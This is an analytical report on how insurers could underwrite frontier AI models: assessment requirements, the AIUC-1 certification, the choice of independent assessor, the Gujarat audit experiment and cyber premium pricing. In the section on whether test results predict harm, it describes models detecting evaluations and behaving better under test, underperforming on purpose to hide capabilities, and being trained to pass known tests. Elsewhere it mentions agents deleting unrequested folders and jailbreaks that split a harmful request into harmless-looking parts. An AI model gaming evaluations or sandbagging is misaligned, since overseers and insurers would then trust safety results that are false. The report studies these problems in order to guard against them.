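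This works better for the company that deploys an agent than for the developer of the model inside it. AIUC argues that assessing only the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment has the right controls. A frontier developer sells one model to thousands of companies, and each gives it different tools, data and permissions. The developer's insurer can test the developer's own products and some typical setups, but not most of the setups customers actually use.

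Model weight security is the area closest to ordinary cyber underwriting. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks, so good safeguard results mean little if the weights are easy to steal. An insurer can require short lists of people with access, physical security keys for those people, and a limit on how fast data can leave the building. It can also hire a team to try to steal the weights. A developer can shorten an access list in a day, but changing how hundreds of researchers work with the weights takes longer. Anthropic set aside at least six weeks and more than 100 technical staff for its security and alignment work in late 2026.

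Security-style checklists for model developers already exist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* includes instructions for auditors to verify training data contracts, check whether technical safeguards are in place and review existing certificates. An insurer could use such a list now, although it would learn more by paying people to try to steal the model's weights. The results of either method would be only weakly linked to claims, because stolen weights are not a common cause of claims and a court might not hold the developer responsible for what the thief did with them.

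### Repairing a fault and restricting a capability

A coverage condition has to treat faults and capabilities differently. If testers get harmful instructions by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, the developer can train a filter to recognise the pattern. If an agent deletes a folder it wasn't told to touch, the developer can make it ask first. The insurer can handle these faults as Coalition handles an exposed login service, and bind the policy once the assessor has checked the repair.

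If an evaluation finds that the model can break into a well-defended network by itself, the developer has no comparable fix. It might remove some dangerous knowledge by retraining the model on different data, but probably not within weeks. It can, however, quickly restrict who uses the capability, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos only to a group of vetted partners. The developer could also check customers' identities, withhold certain tools or watch for suspicious use.

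A high capability score should therefore lead to a tougher safeguard evaluation, much as Marlow needed stronger login protection because it held 80,000 customer records. A model that is bad at biology might need 50 hours of attacks on its biological safeguards, and one that could help somebody grow a dangerous virus might need 500. The insurer would refuse cover only if the safeguards failed the evaluation required for the model's level of capability.

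That approach doesn't work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and once the weights are out, the developer can't close users' accounts or otherwise restrict access. For an open-weight release, an insurer could treat a dangerous capability as sufficient reason to refuse cover, however reliably the model refused harmful requests in testing.

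Restriction also makes it harder for insurers to assess the models they most need to understand, because independent testers may be unable to use them. An insurer with enough bargaining power can solve this by making access for its assessor a condition of cover. Without that power, it would be relying on the developer's own account.

### AIUC-1, the nearest existing practice

AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Much of it reads like a security checklist, requiring a company to limit the data its agent can reach, filter what users type, keep logs and write a plan for when something goes wrong.

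Six of the requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. Testers attack the agent, try to get harmful or off-topic answers from it, check how often it makes things up, and see whether it will use its tools without authorization. They also test for any other risks the company has identified in its product.

A company first chooses which agents to submit. Schellman, an auditing firm that AIUC has accredited, says companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest. The auditor examines the company's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues a certificate that lasts a year. The company pays, and Kvist agreed on the podcast that prices broadly range from five to six figures. Repairs seem to take weeks. AINews describes a voice agent for property enquiries that got its certificate in four weeks, after extra testing and hardening.

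The certificate helps companies get insurance. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a policy, backed by established insurers, that covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements. Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026) reports that Lovable became the first certified platform for coding agents in August 2026. Other certified companies include Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, and Recraft, which generates images. AIUC's competitor Armilla also uses test results, and its underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

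Dattani explained that an insurer can use test failure rates directly in a pricing model. Suppose Marlow's sales agent wrongly promises a refund in one of every 1,000 test conversations. Marlow expects 50,000 conversations a year, and each mistaken refund costs $40, so the expected loss is $2,000. If repairs cut the failure rate by 90%, the expected loss falls to $200. Marlow can calculate this because it knows how many customers it talks to and what a refund costs. An insurer covering a frontier model against a biological attack would have to guess how many capable attackers will try and how much damage an attack would do.

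AIUC-1 would need many changes before it could be used to decide whether to release a frontier model. Its published requirements set no maximum failure rate. Kvist described the standard as largely a matter of disclosure, with each customer judging whether the results are good enough, because a hospital and a shop can accept different risks. That is sensible for a buyer choosing a chatbot, but an insurer must either cover a release or refuse.

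Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* adds that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit and which tools and data to include. It also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society.

AIUC-1's requirements are thinnest on catastrophic misuse. For cyberattacks, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the main evidence it requires is test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is reasonable for a company that builds on somebody else's model, since it could hardly run a bioweapons evaluation itself. But a frontier developer that applied would be supplying its own test results as proof of its safety. Kvist acknowledged that checks for large-scale cyber misuse were among the more contested parts of the standard, because an individual customer may consider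 them overkill.

No insurer appears to have covered a frontier model on such terms. AIUC-1 certifies agentic systems, which combine an agent with its tools, data and permissions. Dattani said the same approach could extend to the underlying general models. Kvist pointed out that the distinction between models and systems is becoming less clear, since Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is already a system of models and tools. A frontier developer could perhaps get a certificate for a product like that, but it would be little evidence of what a criminal could do with the model elsewhere. Trout and colleagues conceded in their essay on AI security that good risk modelling for frontier systems was still missing, and argued in their later report on agents that catastrophic frontier risk needs purpose-built instruments.

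### A specimen requirement

For high-risk AI systems, AIUC recommends recording the model version, the test methods, the pass mark, the findings, the repairs, the retest and an expiry date. A frontier insurer could make these records a condition of coverage. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a developer called Tern Labs wants to release a model called Tern 3.

> This requirement covers Tern 3, build 3.0.4, with the instructions, filters and account checks that Tern Labs will use at public release. Tern Labs gives the assessor that build, a second copy that does not refuse requests, and records of what each filter blocked. Ten qualified testers each attempt 30 misuse tasks that Tern Labs has not seen. They spend at least 400 hours in total and may change their methods as they learn. The model fails if any tester obtains complete, usable help with any task. Two outside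 specialists decide what counts as usable, under written criteria that both parties accept before the test. After a failure, Tern Labs has 21 days to repair the underlying weakness. If it cannot, it may propose a restricted release, which the insurer may decline to cover. After a repair, the assessor repeats every successful attack and spends at least 100 hours on ten new tasks. The insurer binds the policy only after a pass. The result expires after 90 days, or sooner if Tern Labs changes the model or its safeguards in a way that could affect the result.

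The threshold depends on the amount of testing. Ten testers who each try 30 tasks make 300 attempts of about 80 minutes each. If none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1% (three divided by the number of attempts, with 95% confidence). With no successes in only 30 attempts, the rate could be almost 10%. These estimates assume that the attempts are independent and that real attackers resemble the testers, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even a 1% chance per attempt is worrying for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

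The fourth clause is likely to cause the most argument. Two biologists can disagree about whether an incomplete set of instructions would have helped anybody, and a lot of Tern Labs' money will depend on the answer. Agreeing on written criteria beforehand should narrow the dispute, but compliance will still be harder to judge than whether a login setting is on.

Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. At $300 an hour, 400 hours of testing and 100 hours of retesting would cost $150,000. The premium for $2 billion of cover at a 6% rate would be $120 million a year, so testing would take up 0.125% of it. Early cyber insurers stopped sending auditors to small customers because a $1,000 premium couldn't cover the visit. A frontier insurer wouldn't have that problem, but it might struggle to find enough qualified testers, and developers will resent the weeks of delay more than the bill.

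The expiry date reflects how fast these systems change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. (Trout and Dattani of AIUC are among the paper's many authors.)

### Do the results predict harm?

An insurer wants models that pass its evaluation to cause fewer claims than models that fail, but nobody has shown that this happens with frontier models. Risk & Insurance quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as saying that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a test of programming. If an insurer gave a discount for such scores, every applicant would get it.

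This criticism applies more to general benchmarks than to red-teaming. Safeguard evaluations at least try to get a model to help a criminal, which is what the insurer fears, while science exams were never meant to test this. There is also some evidence that dangerous-capability tests, such as those of hacking ability, measure a real danger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that models have by now exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The hacking tests still couldn't show how often such abilities would lead to a loss.

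One difficulty is that test conditions differ from real use. An agent in a test works with imitation files for an hour or two, but a customer may connect it to a payment system and leave it running for weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect both construct validity (whether a test measures what it claims to) and ecological validity (whether its conditions resemble real use). A test that counts refusals could fail on both, because a model may refuse a blunt request for malicious code but write every part of the same program when a user asks for the parts separately.

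Developers can also train their models to pass the test. Gallagher Re observes that they increasingly train on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. If billions in revenue depended on meeting a safety requirement, developers would have a stronger reason to do this, even if they didn't intend to cheat. If Tern Labs learns that its model failed 12 known prompts, the quickest fix is to train it to refuse those 12 and others like them. The specimen requirement therefore uses unseen tasks, but the assessor would have to keep writing new ones.

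Models can also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reports signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better in tests than in real use will look safer than it is. Suppose an agent acts improperly in 1% of real tasks and 1% of the tests it doesn't detect, but in only 0.1% of the tests it does. If it detects 80% of tests, the assessor will measure a rate of 0.28%, and an insurer that relies on that figure will expect just over a quarter of the actual failures.

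Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests were running. Engineers installed that software deliberately, whereas a model may learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Cyber insurers never had this problem with multi-factor authentication, because a login page works the same way whether or not an insurer is scanning it.

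If a model can recognise when it is being tested, some evaluations become less reliable than others. Tests for unwanted actions by agents are affected most, because they measure the model's own choices. A model could also hide a dangerous capability by doing badly on purpose. Tests of a separate filter that blocks certain outputs are affected less, and tests of the security of the weights hardly at all. An insurer worried about this should therefore rely more on controls outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can reach. For agents, AIUC also recommends relying on records of what the system did, because a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took.

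Coalition had scans and claims data for many policyholders, so it could show that those with exposed remote desktop software made more claims. With five frontier developers and perhaps one large loss in 20 years, nobody will be able to do the same for catastrophic risk. Kvist proposes starting with losses in the tens of millions and working up to losses in the tens of billions, gaining insurers' confidence along the way. The smaller losses should produce useful data about mistaken refunds and leaked records. But mistaken refunds and engineered viruses have different causes, so success at predicting refunds would be weak evidence that anyone could predict losses from engineered viruses.

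### What test errors do to a release gate

Suppose developers propose 100 releases and 10 of the models are unsafe. A test catches 70% of the unsafe models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. The table compares it with a test that catches only 30% of the unsafe models.

| | Test catches 70% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models stopped | 7 | 3 |
| Safe models stopped | 9 | 9 |
| Safe models that pass | 81 | 81 |
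| Unsafe models that pass | 3 | 7 |
| All models that pass | 84 | 88 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 3.6% | 8.0% |

With no test, 10% of released models would be unsafe. The better test cuts that share by almost two-thirds, which is a worthwhile reduction. The weaker test lowers it only to 8.0% and still blocks nine safe models.

The insurer might not notice that its test had got worse. If new models learned to recognise the test and detection fell from 70% to 30%, more than twice as many unsafe models would pass. But the total number passing would rise only from 84 to 88, which would look like a modest improvement in the models. The insurer could check the test by occasionally giving the assessor a model in which researchers had planted a fault and seeing whether the assessor found it.

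False alarms also create pressure to allow retests. Even with the better test, nine of the 16 models it stops are safe, so a developer whose model fails can reasonably say that the model is more likely to be safe than not, and will ask for another try. If developers can take the test up to three times without changing the model, and each result is independent, an unsafe model has a 66% chance of passing at least once. Between six and seven of the 10 unsafe models would then get through, and the unsafe share of released models would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. Developers should therefore have to repair a model before retesting it, and the retest should use tasks they have not seen.

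## Choosing the assessor and checking the assessment

An insurer can write a demanding test into its policy and still learn little if the assessor lacks the skill or access to find faults, or has a reason not to look hard. Cyber insurers have faced a version of this problem since the 1990s, and for much of that time they settled for the lightest inspection they could.

### What each cyber method finds

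Suppose Marlow Parts protects its email with multi-factor authentication but has forgotten an old backup server that needs only a password. Marlow will answer "yes" in good faith when the application form asks about multi-factor authentication. An external scan will find the server only if the server can be reached from the internet. An underwriter on the phone might ask about backups and hear the IT manager hesitate. An auditor with a login to Marlow's network would probably find the server on the first day.

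| Method | What it sees | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the applicant believes about its own security | How staff have set up each control, and honest mistakes | A few hours of the applicant's time |
| Outside scan | Exposed systems and known flaws in them | Backups, staff habits, anything behind the firewall | Very little per applicant, once the insurer has the software |
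| Interview | Whether security staff understand their own systems | Whatever they don't know or don't mention | An hour or two of senior people's time |
| Full audit | Settings, internal network, written policies, premises | Changes made after the auditor leaves | Days or weeks of specialist work |

Many insurers keep the questionnaire to avoid upsetting clients, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, although more accurate methods exist.

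The broker has little reason to want more than a form. A broker who earns 10% of Marlow's $25,000 premium gets $2,500 either way, but an audit delays the money from this week to next month and could end the sale. Marlow would probably prefer the form too. If the audit costs $15,000, Marlow needs a 60% discount to recover the cost, and AIG's early discount for certified customers was only 25%, which would be $6,250 here. An insurer that insists on audits therefore loses customers to a rival that doesn't, including the careful customers it most wants.

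CSIS observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify controls that would have let underwriters curb risk as well as price it. This slightly understates what outside scans can verify, but they can't check Marlow's backups.

The same pressure will probably lead to light checks for businesses that merely use AI, because their premiums are too small to pay for much testing. For a frontier developer, testing costs little compared with the premium, and delay is a bigger concern than the expense.

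Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each week of waiting costs about $65 million in revenue. An insurer that approves the model three weeks sooner than its rival would then save the developer more than a year's premium of $120 million. Frontier insurers would therefore probably compete on speed, and an assessor known for finishing quickly would get a lot of work.

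### Who chooses and who pays

Most insurers don't employ people who can examine a frontier model, so they would have to rely on an outside assessor. The party that chooses the assessor doesn't have to be the one that pays.

If the developer chooses and pays the assessor, it can pick people who know its systems and start at once. But the assessor will want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an assessor may still think that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. They warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The usual rules for auditors are also hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An assessor that worked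 only for five frontier developers, and earned the same amount from each, would get 20% of its fees from each one.

AI Frontiers would give the choice to insurers, since they pay if the assessment is wrong. An assessor who misses a serious fault may lose a client, while the insurer may lose $2 billion. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditing on similar grounds, though they stop short of recommending any payment model because there is so little evidence. (AIUC, which would benefit from such a role for insurers, is one of the funders of AVERI, the nonprofit that led their paper, according to Fortune (2026).)

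An insurer that covers several developers has a further advantage because it can use a weakness found at one to decide what to test at the others. Similarly, according to an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing one house than the owner does, because the houses next door become safer too.

But insurers want premiums as well as accurate reports. Suppose Tern Labs asks two insurers for a quote, and the first proposes an assessor known for failing models. Tern Labs goes to the second, and the first loses a premium of $120 million a year. The second may not find out for a long time that its assessor was too lenient. If the premium assumed a 1% annual chance of a $2 billion loss and the assessor passed a model with a 3% chance, the insurer would still have an 86% chance of going five years without a claim. By then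 the underwriter who made the sale may well have been promoted. So having its own capital at risk leads an insurer to choose a better assessor, but the effect is much weaker when insurers are competing hard and claims are rare.

A pool could remove the competition for customers. Every developer would pay a levy into a common fund, and the pool's staff would choose the assessor, so no assessor could win work by being lenient to a particular developer. If the developers owned the pool, though, they would control its budget and could leave it too little money to hire good staff.

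A government agency has no premium to lose, and a legislature can give it the power to demand access. But it can rarely match what developers pay the same experts, and ministers may want to help a national champion or punish a company that has criticised them. A government could avoid some of these problems by assigning private assessors instead of doing the tests itself. Researchers from American universities, working with an Indian state's pollution regulator, tried that arrangement on factories, and their experiment is the best available evidence on the question.

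### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an independent environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Under rules that looked strict, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

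In practice, nobody trusted the audit reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

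1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

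Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories under the old rules, where auditors were not expecting them. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% as only just within it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

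Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because many auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at factories they were randomly assigned to than at factories that had hired them.

Pollution fell as well. Six months after the last audits, average readings at the factories under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

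The regulator's use of penalties explains this pattern, because honest reports made a difference where the factory expected serious punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the factory was less than 50% over the limit.

The pollution result is somewhat fragile because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The finding on false reports is much firmer. Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes had the largest effect because they introduced them all together. However, pollution readings under the new rules jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus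 had a separate effect. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and, more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

Gujarat kept the central idea of assigning auditors at random. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring this, and 3ie, which helped fund the research, says the revised scheme cited the study.

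### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives seems likely to hold for AI. An assessor has less to gain from a false pass if the developer can't dismiss them, their fee is fixed, and someone else may repeat their work. Gujarat also shows that formal safeguards achieve little by themselves. It already certified and rotated auditors and could revoke their licences, but they still misreported more than a quarter of readings. Several proposals for AI auditing rely mainly on similar safeguards.

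Checking an assessor of AI systems is harder, however. A college could measure the same chimney a week later and compare the result with the auditor's. But if one team of testers gets past Tern 3's safeguards and another doesn't, the second team may have been careless or just unlucky. Paying assessors for accuracy would require a better measure than a single repeat test.

Random assignment would also cost more, because an AI assessor may need weeks to learn a developer's systems, while an environmental auditor can start work at an unfamiliar factory in a morning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive. Collusion would also be easier than among hundreds of factories, because five developers and a handful of qualified assessors would soon all know each other.

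Better pollution reports changed behaviour only where the regulator acted on them. Similarly, an honest report that Tern 3 is unsafe does little good if Tern Labs can take the model to another insurer or release it uninsured.

### How much an assessor can see

An "audit" can mean three weeks of testing through a website or several years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of a report know what kind of audit it describes.

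| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of remote tests, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Anything the developer hides; gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; problems outside the sample | About $1 million or more |
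| 3, high | Years, with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating, down to its hardware | Deliberate deception | New methods of evasion; chips that someone tampered with before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

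The authors describe the costs as loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Level 1 resembles the cyber questionnaire in that the assessor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, but it adds tests of the model. The specimen requirement for Tern 3, which includes 400 hours of attacks, would be a demanding version of level 1. The assessor would learn a good deal about Tern 3's safeguards but not whether Tern Labs was running a more dangerous model internally.

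For an insurer with a $2 billion limit, level 2 looks like the sensible minimum. Even $4 million a year for level 3 would be only about 3% of a $120 million premium. The shortage of assessors is a bigger constraint than the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment, with perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR.

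### Embedded assessors in autumn 2026

Some of those people now work inside the developers. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic can't veto but can require METR to redact.

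METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions had hidden almost nothing important to the conclusions.

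OpenAI followed in November, introducing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These pilots are fairly narrow in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo Research may explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

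OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI ran it voluntarily.

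Assessors embedded in the AI company can see things that an insurer's tester would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they happened much earlier in development. An embedded assessor could also start before the model is finished, which would shorten the wait.

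An insurer should still not bind a policy on these reports alone. Knowing whether AI speeds up Anthropic's research is important, but it doesn't help an insurer judge how well the company's filters stop someone making a weapon. A six-week review also covers only a small part of a twelve-month policy period. The developers chose these assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement if they disliked a report. An insurer that reads only the public version may also be missing the evidence it most needs.

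Some of this is easy to fix by contract. An insurer could require the developer to show it the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement, let it question the assessors without the developer present, and tell it promptly if an assessor's access is reduced or ended. The insurer would then need its own assessor only for questions the embedded team had not covered. Anthropic might object that an insurer working for several developers could leak its secrets to competitors, so the insurer would probably have to restrict the report to a few named people.

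### Laws that license private verifiers

American legislators have mostly approached the choice of assessor through licensing. The economist and law professor Gillian Hadfield has long argued for "regulatory markets", in which governments set the goals and license private companies to regulate. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents these markets as a way to bring private investment and invention into regulation.

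Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary scheme in which a developer that accepted oversight by a licensed private body would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which calls these bodies "independent verification organizations", and has since joined OpenAI, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues note.

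The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill has backing from both parties but was still a proposal in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) published an opinion article supporting it.

California's failed SB 813 was closer to Ball's idea, and AI Frontiers predicts that similar bills will return. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Connecticut has gone furthest, enacting a law in spring 2026 that sets up a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not protect it completely.

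AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under all of these schemes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* answers that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be separate, but the factory, the auditor and the regulator in Gujarat were separate too. A licence can keep out incompetent verifiers, and the threat of losing it may deter outright fraud, but it doesn't stop a developer from trying all five of Connecticut's verifiers and hiring the most lenient.

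Legislators could fix this within the licensing model by keeping the list of approved verifiers, collecting the fees centrally and having the state assign a verifier to each developer. An insurer could then make the verifier's report a condition of cover, and add its own tests if it thought the report was too lenient.

### Auditing the assessor

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and four licensed assessors share the 20 assessments. A central body, run by an insurance pool or a regulator, assigns the assessors and pays a flat $600,000 for each assessment. The total is $12 million a year, or $2.4 million per developer.

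The central body would first need blind retests, in which a second assessor tests the same build without knowing the first one's result, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But retesting 20% of 20 assessments means four retests a year, or one for each of the four assessors. An assessor that gets one result in four wrong would have a 75% chance of going undetected that year, even if the retests were perfect.

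Planted faults would give more information. The central body would ask Tern Labs for a copy of Tern 3 with one safeguard secretly weakened, and send it to the assessor alongside the real one. Because the central body knows about the fault, it wouldn't have to argue about whether the assessor was right. If each assessor gets six such copies a year and must find at least five of the faults, an assessor that normally finds 90% of such faults will pass 89% of the time, and one that normally finds half will pass 11% of the time. Accuracy pay could depend on the same score. The faults would have to resemble real ones, or assessors would just become good at spotting planted ones.

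Assessors should rotate less often for AI developers than for factories. If an assessor stays with a developer for three years and its successor works alongside it for the last few months, the developer doesn't have to explain its systems from scratch to a new team every year. The assessor's staff should also have to wait before taking a job at a company they have examined. That rule will be unpopular because developers pay very well and few other employers need the same skills, so the central body may have to pay people while they wait.

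The central body should publish assessors' records, including the planted faults they missed and the passes that a retest overturned. It should also publish every assessment that starts, including unfinished ones, so that a developer can't end an assessment that is going badly and present the next one as the first. Cyber insurers lost much of what they could have learned from breaches because lawyers kept the findings confidential. An AI insurer's contracts would need to include the right to see such findings from the beginning.

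The assessor's liability is the hardest part to get right. An assessor that earns a $600,000 fee can't pay for a $2 billion disaster, and if it had to, nobody sensible would examine the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues make this point and suggest protecting assessors who work in good faith and follow established practice, as long as the law still holds either the developer or the assessor responsible. Assessors also need protection from developers that sue over an unwelcome result.

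A workable compromise would be to make the assessor liable to the insurer for carelessness, up to perhaps ten times its fee, and for the whole loss if it lied. American courts have often limited who can sue an auditor over a careless report, so the contract should name the insurer as entitled to rely on the assessor's report. An assessor would be careless if it skipped tests it had agreed to run, or reported 400 hours of work after doing 150, but not merely because it missed something. A court could also compare the assessor's work with the retests. If three other teams found the fault within a day, the assessor would need to explain why it had missed it.

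## Setting the limit and price, and where the insurer's interest departs from the public's

An underwriter has to turn the assessor's report into an offer meant to protect the insurer. That offer also protects the public if both lose money from the same events. With a frontier model, their losses will often differ because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, even when the harm to the public exceeds it.

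### From the report to an offer

Tern Labs has asked for a $500 million limit on Tern 3. The underwriter can accept the request, refuse it, or change the premium, deductible or limit.

If the testers never got past the safeguards and Tern Labs has repaired the weaknesses they found, the underwriter accepts at the ordinary premium. If Tern Labs' shopping agent keeps placing orders nobody wanted, a higher deductible makes sense. Those losses are small and frequent, and Tern Labs can prevent them, so it should pay the first few million dollars itself. A higher premium suits a risk that the insurer thinks it understands but that is bigger than usual, perhaps because Tern 3 will have twice as many users as the last model the insurer covered. A lower limit suits a risk the assessor couldn't evaluate. If nobody had time to test Tern 3 with hospital software, the insurer might offer $500 million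 overall but set a smaller cap, called a sublimit, of $50 million for harm in hospitals.

An insurer should refuse coverage when a higher premium can't fix the problem. If a model's safeguards are broken and the insurer quotes a very high premium instead of refusing, the developers most likely to accept are those who know their model is worse than the evaluation report suggests.

Cyber insurers used most of these tools after the ransomware losses. They raised prices and deductibles, lowered sublimits and in some cases introduced co-insurance, under which the customer pays a fixed share of each loss (PropertyCasualty360, *The state of the cyber insurance market in 2025*, 2025). But some of the tightening applied to whole industries instead of individual applicants. Industry representatives told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that insurers had cut limits for healthcare and education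 (GAO, 2021). A hospital with excellent security could therefore get a lower limit because criminals had attacked other hospitals.

### What cyber premiums followed

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to help cyber insurance grow. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the hope was that insurers would discover which controls worked and give discounts for them, much as fire insurance encourages people to install sprinklers.

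American insurers have to file their pricing formulas, called rate schedules, with state regulators, so outsiders can check how far this happened. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 96 rate schedules filed between 2007 and 2017 and found three pricing methods.

The simplest cyber insurance policies charged every customer the same premium. One insurer assumed a 0.2% chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60, and charged $153 after adding its margin. Other insurers set a base premium according to the customer's size. In one schedule it rose from $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets to $45,000 for one with up to $100 billion. An adjustment for industry might then take 15% off for an accounting firm and add 20% for a school. Romanosky writes in a summary of the research that only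 the more sophisticated policies also used information about security. One Californian insurer multiplied the premium by 0.8 to 0.9 if the applicant had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.1 to 1.2 if it did neither.

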